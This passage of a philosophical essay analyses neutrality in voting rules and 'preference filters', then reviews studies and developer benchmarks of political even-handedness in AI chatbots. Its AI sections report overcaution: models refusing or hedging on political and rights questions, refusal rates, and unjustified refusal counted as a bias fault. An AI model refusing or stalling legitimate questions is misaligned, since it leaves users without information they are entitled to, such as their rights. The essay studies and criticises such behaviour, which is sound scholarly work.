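A filter replaces the sum of the *d*ᵢ with the sum of *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is person *i*'s weight. Under the worth filter, *w*ᵢ is 0 for the 15 believers and 1 for everyone else, and the market wins by 45 to 40. If three believers exchange ballots with three of the market's supporters, there are still 45 ballots for the market and 55 against. But three of the ballots in favor now belong to believers and have weight 0, so the market loses by 43 to 42. The filter therefore violates anonymity, since exchanging ballots changed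 the result.

But it satisfies May's neutrality. If everybody reverses their original ballot, the filtered count becomes 40 for the market and 45 against, which reverses the result. A designer could therefore truthfully call a rule built on contempt for one religion "neutral" in the voting theorist's sense. Conversely, a town charter that requires a two-thirds majority for any change to the square violates May's neutrality, because it favors whatever is already in place. But it need not favor any conception of the good, since it would protect an existing market as firmly as an existing ban.

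Anonymity is closer to the liberal idea but still differs from it. The vote that established a church satisfied anonymity and all of May's other conditions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that an AI system that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity. It also points out that people who are more affected by a system may deserve more consideration, which anonymity rules out. If the town gave double weight to residents who live on the square because they would hear the most noise, it would violate anonymity without taking sides between religions.

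Mishra holds that a truly democratic way of training AI must give all raters the same weight. A weaker condition, that no single rater may dictate the result, would still allow two raters to decide everything together. But equal weights don't settle which voting rule to use, and that choice can determine whether a grieving user gets a religious reply or a general one.

A filter that depends on people's reasons creates a further problem for these axioms. Suppose two residents both rank "no market" above "market". One wants to sleep, and the other thinks nobody should trade on Sundays. The external-preference filter gives the first resident's preference a weight of 1 and the second's a weight of 0. If a ballot contains only a ranking, their ballots are identical, and the filter has to treat them differently according to who cast them, which anonymity forbids.

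The designer could respond by making the reason part of the ballot. People could then swap ballots, reasons included, without changing the result, so the filter would satisfy anonymity. But the designer of the worth filter could likewise print each voter's religion on the ballot, and a rule that ignored every ballot marked with the despised faith would also be formally anonymous. The axiom doesn't determine what information belongs on a ballot, so anyone who defends the external-preference filter and rejects the worth filter needs a further argument about which differences between people may affect their weight.

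### Filters that name a faith

The worth, decline and peace filters fail the test of equal treatment because they name one faith and give its members none of the input that everyone else receives. Their designers' motives don't affect this result, since an auditor could see that a town's filter was unequal by reading the rule, without knowing why the town adopted it.

The designer of the peace filter might reply that she would have excluded the mountaineers if they had caused the quarrels. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's "neutrality of disposition" supports her, since it allows a state to accommodate one group more than another as long as it would have done the same for the other if their situations had been reversed. Patten objects that a state could then promote Catholicism because it thinks Catholicism is true, provided it would promote any other religion it came to think true. He also imagines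 a soccer referee who favors whichever team is losing to make the match more exciting, and whom we would hardly call neutral. The peace filter's designer may be consistent, and even justified if nothing else would stop the violence, but she is still treating the believers unequally.

### A general rule with one group in its way

The external-preference filter is harder to judge because it applies one rule to everybody. Its defenders can compare it to the open field. All residents have the same right to have their personal preferences counted, and if the 15 believers have few such preferences about the market, they are like cricketers who cannot make up a team.

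Critics can instead compare the filter to the lacrosse tax. That tax also applies to everyone, since anyone who buys a ticket pays it and anyone can avoid it by following another sport. Patten still considers it unfair because it burdens an activity valued by only some conceptions of the good. The filter likewise burdens only outlooks, such as the believers' faith, that include views about how other people should live. If the comparison holds, applying the same rule to everyone is not enough for equal accommodation.

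The designer can reasonably answer that the filter is a fair limit on people's self-determination. Patten objects to the lacrosse tax partly because lacrosse has no essential connection with justice, and he allows that such limits can be fair if just background conditions require them. The filter may meet that condition if Dworkin was right that people's chances should not depend on whether their neighbors approve of them, but it probably does not if Hart was right that a majority can act on such preferences and still treat the minority as equals.

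Patten denies neutral treatment to conceptions hostile to other people's self-determination, because accommodating them would take from others the opportunity that neutrality is meant to secure. He later illustrated this with a racist who wants to receive public services in an all-white setting. Denise Réaume had suggested that the state should start with a presumption in favor of equal effects, which the burdens on other people could defeat. On that view, the racist has a claim that other people's interests outweigh. Patten thinks the racist has no claim to begin with, because limiting his opportunity is not unfair if it is done only to protect others' equal citizenship.

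This exclusion probably does not cover the 15 believers. They want to stop the traders from trading on Sundays, but so do the 40 residents who want quiet, and a ban would not make the traders second-class citizens in the way that segregated services would make Black citizens second-class. Even if the state could disregard the wish to impose a Sabbath on everyone, this would not justify the filters that name the faith, because they also drop its members' wishes about their own lives, such as the wish to walk to a service without passing stalls. The exclusion also does not justify the whole external-preference filter, which drops even a villager's friendly wish that the chess players should get the hall.

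The designer of the worth filter might appeal to another of Patten's exceptions, which allows the state to disregard a conception so worthless that its holders are better off failing to fulfill it, even if they never find a better one. The designer would then have to show that the believers themselves gain when the town ignores their wishes, and calling their religion a superstition does not show that.

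### Crucifixes and Christmas trees

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues that Patten's test fails to detect symbolic favoritism. Tahzib takes up her examples: crucifixes in Italian courtrooms, Christmas trees and nativity scenes sponsored by Western states, and the taxpayer-funded chaplain who opens sessions of the US Senate with a prayer. None of these seems to take away anyone's liberty, resources or abilities, so people keep a fair opportunity to live by other conceptions. If that opportunity is the whole basis of neutral treatment, displays that are plainly not neutral pass the test.

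Patten says he used to see symbolic favoritism as a kind of tax, because people who follow a disfavored conception have to put up with a message that they do not fully belong. Cordelli's examples persuaded him to add another value to the basis of his test, something like fair access to the state's symbolic resources. With this addition, the test does apply to crucifixes in courtrooms.

Tahzib thinks this repair makes the test far too demanding. He argues that if a state-funded Christmas tree reduces people's opportunity to live a non-Christian life, then a state-funded advertisement for jobs in the National Health Service also reduces their opportunity to pursue a career outside medicine. It would be hard to find a policy that passed. Patten had rejected neutrality of effect for the same reason.

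The comparison with the advertisement seems weak. If fair access to symbols is a separate value, Patten does not need to claim that a Christmas tree makes any way of life harder. The advertisement recruits staff for a service that people of nearly every outlook use, and it doesn't suggest that accountants are lesser citizens. But Tahzib is right that the repaired test needs a limit. Holidays, street names and coins carry symbols, and few states distribute them evenly. Patten can say that most such departures are small and easily outweighed, but he then has to explain how to distinguish them from serious ones.

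Preference filters give Patten a good reason to keep the added value. Suppose a faith has a single member in a town of 100 and the town sets his weight to 0. One ballot hardly ever decides a vote, so he loses almost no practical opportunity. But the town has announced that he is the one resident whose wishes do not count. Patten had already recognized this kind of harm in 2012, when he argued that denying marriage to same-sex couples sends them a disparaging message as well as limiting what they can do.

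Cordelli's other cases concern how treatment relates to reasons. In one, a state enacts laws that accommodate everyone equally but justifies them on theological grounds. She thinks these laws are not neutral, although they pass Patten's test. Patten replies that defenders of neutral justification usually look for the best reason a charitable observer could find for a law, which here would be equality, so they would also count these laws as neutral. He finds the religious motive slightly troubling and is willing to add a separate principle against it. The same reply would apply to a designer who weighted all preferences equally because he thought God had commanded it.

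In another case, a government sends humanitarian aid through a religious organization because that is the most effective way to deliver it. Cordelli considers this neutral, since the government does not prefer religious lives to others. Patten thinks it departs from neutrality because it selectively benefits people with one religious view, though the departure may well be justified. His larger concession is that his argument from fairness cannot explain what is wrong with perfectionist policies that impose no burdens on third parties. He suggests that a principle against paternalism might.

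### Whether equal treatment needs a theory of justice

Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, doubts that anyone can identify equal treatment without first settling what justice requires. He changes the philanthropist's choice to one between two elementary schools that need money for after-school activities. The school in a rich neighborhood can easily raise the money itself, while the one in a poor neighborhood can raise hardly any. Giving them equal amounts may not treat them as equals. Another approach would be to choose the policy midway between those that adherents of each conception most prefer. This would move a liberal state halfway toward adherents who oppose religious freedom, which it should not do.

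In his 2014 book, Patten says that a state must accommodate conceptions of the good equally "relative to an appropriate baseline," which he takes to be fair opportunity for self-determination. Lister therefore suspects that neutrality of treatment is a form of neutrality of effect that counts only direct effects, measured from a particular baseline. Patten replies that he does not mind the label, because he would still be defending a version of the effect test that avoids the faults of the others. He adds that his test requires equal treatment of conceptions of the good, not of persons. A background theory of justice determines what persons are owed, and he acknowledges that he assumes one.

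That reply leads to Lister's main question, which is why the background theory has to be Patten's. A perfectionist could accept equal treatment but define a fair starting point as one in which everyone has a fair opportunity to flourish. If she thinks meaningful work is a large part of a good life, she will judge an economy partly by how it distributes opportunities for such work. She can treat conceptions of the good equally from that starting point. A liberal who insisted on neutral reasons for the starting point could rule this out, but Patten does not insist on them.

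Patten answers that the perfectionist's arrangements may leave people who care more about leisure than about meaningful work with fewer resources and opportunities to live as they want. He thinks this is unfair to them whether or not they are right about leisure. The perfectionist can respond that these people had the same chance of meaningful work as everyone else and chose not to take it. Patten's answer will convince people who already think the state owes citizens a fair chance to pursue the aims they actually have, which is a substantive view about justice.

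The need for a background theory does little to justify the filters that name a faith. The example of the rich and poor schools shows that unequal inputs can be fair when one side needs more, but none of the three designers claims that the believers need less of a say than their neighbors. The fairness of the external-preference filter depends much more on which theory we choose. If justice guarantees people only a fair chance to shape their own lives, the filter gives the believers everything they are owed. If it also guarantees them an equal part in deciding what sort of town they live in, the filter stops them from using that part for much of what they wanted.

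## Neutrality as a matter of degree, and how it is measured in AI systems

Tahzib combines the tests of neutrality, whereas philosophers who defend one test usually offer it as a replacement for the others. He points out that the standard objections to each test rely on the other tests, as when critics fault a test of aims for ignoring effects. He concludes that neutrality has three dimensions (justification, intention and effect) and that a state can be more or less neutral on each. He places Patten's neutrality of treatment under effect, along with views about equal opportunity.

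### Why Tahzib rejects thresholds

The simplest way to combine the tests is to require a state to pass all of them. Tahzib considers and rejects a version of this view in which a state is neutral only if it does not justify its actions by appealing to a controversial conception of the good, does not aim to promote one, and does not make it "exceedingly difficult" for anyone to live by a reasonable conception. The last condition is easier to meet than neutrality of effect because it limits hardship but does not require equal results.

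The limit is hard to set. If it is "exceedingly difficult," hardly any state would count as neutral, because in a country of millions almost any law will make life that hard for somebody with a reasonable but eccentric way of life. If it is "virtually impossible," a state can greatly favor one religion and still count as neutral, as long as it remains barely possible to practice the others.

Tahzib also objects to the yes-or-no verdict because a state that gives one church a small tax exemption and a state that takes its whole legal code from scripture would both count as non-neutral. He places real states between two extremes that he thinks are impossible in practice. In a maximally neutral state, officials justify and pursue only public values such as health and peace, and no policy has a noticeably unequal effect. In a maximally perfectionist state, officials might justify every law by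 the Bible, aim only at Christian ideals and severely disadvantage everyone else.

On Tahzib's version, a state is neutral *to the extent that* it meets the three requirements of neutral aim, effect and justification. A state therefore becomes more neutral as it makes its effects less unequal. Rawls accepted that giving up neutrality of effect might lead to "an excessively secular public life," and thought people might have to accept such results with regret. Burleigh Wilkins asked whether regret is enough, and Tahzib thinks a state that aspires to neutrality should at least try to prevent the worst effects or compensate for them.

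### How much each dimension counts

Tahzib does not say how to weigh one dimension against another. Suppose we could score two towns from 0 to 10 on justification, aim and effect. Ashby scores 9, 8 and 3, and Barton scores 5, 8 and 7. With equal weights, each totals 20. Doubling the weight of justification puts Ashby ahead by 29 to 25, while doubling the weight of effect puts Barton ahead by 27 to 23. We can rank two towns without choosing weights only if one does at least as well as the other on every dimension. Tahzib's account therefore ranks some states and leaves many pairs unranked.

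There may be no correct set of weights. Tahzib cites the philosophers Frances Kamm and Shelly Kagan, who argued that how much a factor matters can depend on what else is true of the case. For example, an unequal effect might count more heavily against a town's neutrality if its officials had wanted that effect.

Tahzib suggests asking why neutrality matters. People who value it as a form of respect, as Larmore does, will tend to give most weight to justification. Andrew Lister bases neutrality on civic friendship, and compares citizens to a married couple who set aside reasons that one of them rejects so that they can act together. Tahzib replies that civic friendship also supports neutrality of effect and aim. The couple are hardly acting together if every decision happens to suit the husband, even if they both accept every reason they discuss. The same is true if the wife recommends a religious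 school for its good teaching while secretly hoping that their child will become religious.

Tahzib suggests that many defenders of neutrality may agree about the three dimensions and differ only about their weights. This seems too generous, since George Sher wrote that any acceptable interpretation must treat neutrality as a property of justifications "rather than their effects," which gives effects no weight. But Tahzib's account is useful even to someone who rejects his diagnosis, because it requires anyone who calls a system "fairly neutral" to say on which dimension.

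### The argument that AI cannot be politically neutral

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" to AI. They argue that no AI system can be completely neutral, but that developers can approximate neutrality and often should.

Political neutrality here means not favoring some political viewpoints over others. This is broader than liberal neutrality, which lets a state take a position on the minimum wage. A chatbot that explains both sides of the minimum wage debate therefore does more than most liberals require of the state.

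The argument that neutrality is impossible has several parts, which apply to different conceptions of neutrality. One is that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are themselves a position. Another is that silence favors whichever side is already stronger. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss a strike may help the employer. Both points concern what an answer says or brings about, so they don't show that the developers wanted to help the employer or thought the employer's way of life was better. The point about moderates also doesn't rule out equal treatment, since a model can explain two positions without recommending the midpoint.

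Fisher and colleagues also argue that the idea of neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility. They are right, but Patten's example of Denmark and Norway shows that a country can stay neutral in a foreign quarrel for reasons that are not impartial.

Their argument does apply to aims when they discuss evaluation. They say that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a decision or fully discern a decision-maker's intent. But this shows only that outsiders cannot be certain a developer's aim was neutral. The developer may still have had a neutral aim, and Kramer's method requires only identifying the aim that best explains the public evidence.

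The technical part of the argument is that the texts and human ratings developers use for training contain biases, and a model's answers vary at random, so a model balanced on average can still give one user a slanted answer. These are again facts about outputs. Fisher and colleagues mention that people sometimes bias training data on purpose, which could violate neutrality of aim, but developers don't have to do this.

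They begin with a definition from Rawls under which the state must do nothing "intended to favor" a particular doctrine, so an accidental slant is not a violation. Near the end, they grant that neutrality of justification may be possible for someone who accepts that it rests on values such as tolerance. Their title therefore claims more than their argument supports. They give good reasons to think that exactly equal effects are unattainable and that aims are hard to verify, but they don't show that neutral treatment or neutral justification is impossible.

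### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques. Some apply to a single output, some to a system's behavior as a whole, and one to the "ecosystem" of all AI systems in use.

| Level | Technique | What happens | A main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may not learn what they need, such as their rights |
| Output | Avoidance | The model gives related information but no direct answer | A stray fact can look like an endorsement |
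| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers are long, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output | Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still do harm |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model answers consistently, whoever asks | It cannot adapt to the user |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's slant | It may reinforce that slant |
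| System | System transparency | Developers publish the system's known slants | Users who know of a slant can still be swayed |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different slants coexist | Contradictory answers may confuse people |

They compare the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. No technique does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on the user's control. They rate reflective neutrality and both kinds of transparency as lacking fairness, so it is odd to call these techniques approximations of neutrality. Labeling a slanted answer is honest but doesn't remove the slant.

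A system can be neutral at one level and partial at another. Each refusal may be neutral, but a model that refuses only questions from conservatives is slanted overall. A model that gives everybody the same slanted answer is still consistent across users. Neutrality through diversity does not require any single system to be neutral, much as Kymlicka's cultural marketplace does not require any one group to be. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a diverse market of AI systems does not yet exist, since most models they knew of leaned liberal.

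The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.3 to see which output techniques the models already used. They decided in advance how a model should respond to each kind of question. They wanted direct answers to questions about voting and universal human rights, refusals of harmful requests, and several viewpoints on matters of political opinion. For the political opinion category, they wrote 150 questions in 20 formats each, or 3,000 prompts in total.

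GPT-4o came closest to what the researchers wanted. It gave several viewpoints on 99.3 percent of the opinion prompts and refused all 30 harmful requests. R1 took a side without saying so on about 21 percent of the opinion prompts, and Llama did so on about 8 percent. Claude was cautious on questions about universal rights, where the researchers wanted it to be direct, and gave several viewpoints on 69 percent of them.

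These figures come from models that are now old, and GPT-4o labeled all the responses, including its own. Two people checked a small sample, with 75 percent agreement. A bigger problem is that a model's score depends on which technique the researchers chose, and they describe that choice as subjective. Claude lost marks because they had decided that human rights call for a direct answer and gun control does not. Most liberals would agree with that decision, but the experiment cannot test it because it is part of the scoring.

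### Approval from both sides

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the judgment to the public. It defines a neutral response by how people on opposing sides of an issue rate it.

Let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the average approval, from 0 to 1, that the two sides give to response *y*. A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral response, called the point of maximum equal approval, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|.

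Suppose four responses score (0.40, 0.40), (0.60, 0.70), (0.68, 0.69) and (0.75, 0.48). The first might be a refusal that annoys both sides equally. It has no gap, but it is not on the frontier, because both sides prefer the third response. The other three are on the frontier, with gaps of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.27, so the third is the neutral one.

Stray and colleagues reach this definition by first asking what neutrality is for, as Tahzib recommends. Drawing on mediation research, they answer that neutrality keeps both sides' trust. They reject the idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind, because such an AI would have to hide the facts most likely to change minds.

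Their study covered 20 disputed issues in the United States, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue, they used a standard survey question to divide people into two sides and took ten prompts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted, from Reddit posts. Each prompt had eight responses. Five were the default answers of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama Maverick and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph.

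The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each participant rated four responses on seven statements, which produced 208,152 ratings. The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response," where 0 means strong disagreement and 1 means strong agreement.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
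| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On every issue, at least one kind of response scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced response was the point of maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind of response was that point on more than three. The default responses of four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives.

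Grok shows why a small average gap between the two sides is not enough for neutrality. Its default responses were almost perfectly balanced on average, but they were on the frontier for only one issue, because another response usually pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. The average also combined large gaps in opposite directions. Liberals liked its answers on abortion more than conservatives did, and the reverse was true for taxes on the wealthy.

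On average, each side's approval was only about 0.06 lower when it got the balanced response instead of one that argued its own case. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as 26 percent for conservatives on abortion. Some people did not want to see the other side represented, including an opponent of school vouchers who complained that there were "not two sides of this coin."

### What equal approval leaves out

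People's approval of a response partly reflects their agreement with it. Participants rated a response that argued only their own side about as fair as the balanced one, with a difference of 2 percent or less. One side's approval is therefore weak evidence that a response is fair, and a test of fairness has to rely mostly on comparing ratings between the sides.

The study also has practical limits. All the participants were Americans who take online surveys, and they were mostly women and fairly young. They read single responses of about 150 words to questions that other people had asked, so the results may not carry over to long conversations. GPT-5.4 wrote all the balanced responses. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push neutral answers toward the truth, but they leave this for later research.

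Approval is one effect an answer has on its readers, but it is different from the effect Patten defines, because an answer can please Calvinists without making Calvinism more popular or easier to practice. The measure also needs no baseline, because it compares how satisfied the two sides are in the end. In this respect it resembles the equal satisfaction that Garimella describes.

Averaging within each side can hide a small group. Suppose a chatbot summarizes the dispute over the Sunday market. The 45 supporters give its summary an average approval of 0.64. On the other side, the 40 residents who want quiet give it 0.80, because it explains the noise problem well. The 15 religious objectors give it 0.20, because it treats their reason as a curiosity. The average for all 55 opponents is

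(40 × 0.80 + 15 × 0.20) / 55 ≈ 0.64.

The two sides approve almost equally, and the summary looks neutral.

Stray and colleagues recognize that deciding who counts as a side is hard. They suggest a method that picks *k* positions to represent a population of *n* people and guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k*. In a town of 100, the 15 believers would have this guarantee only if the method picked at least seven positions, since 100/7 is about 14 and 100/6 is about 17. If it picked only two positions, a group would need at least 50 people to be guaranteed representation.

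### Developers' own measures

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measures political even-handedness by comparing a model's responses to paired prompts (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). A pair might ask for help with the same topic from a Democratic and a Republican perspective. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

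Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic regards the differences among the top four as very small. It also found that Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, at 46 percent, and that Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 percent.

The comparison between companies is not quite fair. Anthropic ran its own models with standing instructions to be even-handed, which it says can make an appreciable difference, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without them. Another concern is that a Claude model graded other Claude models, though GPT-5 agreed with its judgments of even-handedness 92 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful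 and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, a failure that a test of equal treatment should catch.

OpenAI grades each answer separately. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five political slants for each topic. GPT-5 then scored answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, for these faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
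- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to engage without good reason

The worst scores for two older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI found about 30 percent less bias in GPT-5. Strongly worded liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. Even OpenAI's sample answers illustrating objectivity did not score 0, so the company also treats neutrality as a matter of degree.

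OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because people seldom ask slanted political questions. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, an overall rate of one biased response in 10,000 would mean that a tenth of the political responses were biased.

Both sets of scores date from late 2025, and the companies have since released newer models, including the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 that Stray and colleagues tested. Of the five defaults, GPT-5.4 had the largest gap between liberal and conservative approval in the ratings by people, a less favorable result than OpenAI's own measure gave its predecessor. The two results can both be right, since the versions differ and an answer can cover both sides evenly and still please one of them more.

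Neutrality can also be measured by how much slant readers perceive. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the instructions, many models gave answers that users found more neutral and trusted more.

| Measure | What it compares | Who judges | Conception it comes closest to |
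|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | Approval of the same answer by opposing sides | The public | Effect |
| Hall and coauthors | Perceived slant of answers | The public | Effect |
| Anthropic | Answers to mirrored requests | An AI model | Treatment |
| OpenAI | Each answer with a list of faults | An AI model | Treatment, in part |

OpenAI's measure only partly fits, because some of the faults it counts don't involve unequal treatment. A model that gave left-wing opinions to half its users and right-wing opinions to the other half might treat the two sides equally, but it would still score badly for expressing opinions.

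None of these measures shows a developer's aim or justification. A company could make its model even-handed out of respect for users, to keep a government contract, or because arguments about bias hurt sales, and the scores would be the same. Anthropic has published some of the character traits it trains into Claude, including a wish that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. That text, like other developers' specifications, is better evidence of the company's aim than a score of 95 percent.

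### Balanced answers and unequal counts

These measures apply to what a model writes when somebody asks about politics or a related subject, whereas a preference filter operates when an aggregator counts what people want.

Suppose the town uses one chatbot to explain the dispute over the Sunday market and to count residents' replies to a survey. When asked, the chatbot writes equally good essays for and against the market, and both sides like its summary of the dispute. It then gives the replies of the 15 believers a weight of 0, as the council instructed, and reports that the market has won by 45 to 40. The chatbot could still get a perfect score for even-handedness, because nobody tested the count. If a separate program removed the 15 replies beforehand, even someone who studied the chatbot closely would find nothing wrong with it.

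A filter can also act during training. A developer might discard every rating from members of one faith, then train the model to present both sides of a list of political topics. The model would do well on those topics, but the missing ratings could still affect how it replies to someone who is grieving or asks how to raise a child. A test built around party platforms may include few such questions.

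The measurement can even apply the same discount as the filter. If researchers recruit a panel with no members of the faith, the members' approval has a weight of 0 in the results, and a response that every member would hate can be the point of maximum equal approval.

A low neutrality score does not prove that anyone filtered preferences. A model can lean toward one side because of the texts it learned from, even if its developers counted every rater equally.

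An auditor who suspects a filter has to test the count directly. The auditor could adapt Anthropic's method, which changes the political side of a request and holds the task constant, by keeping the same 100 survey replies and changing only which residents gave them. If that changes the result, the count violates May's condition of anonymity.
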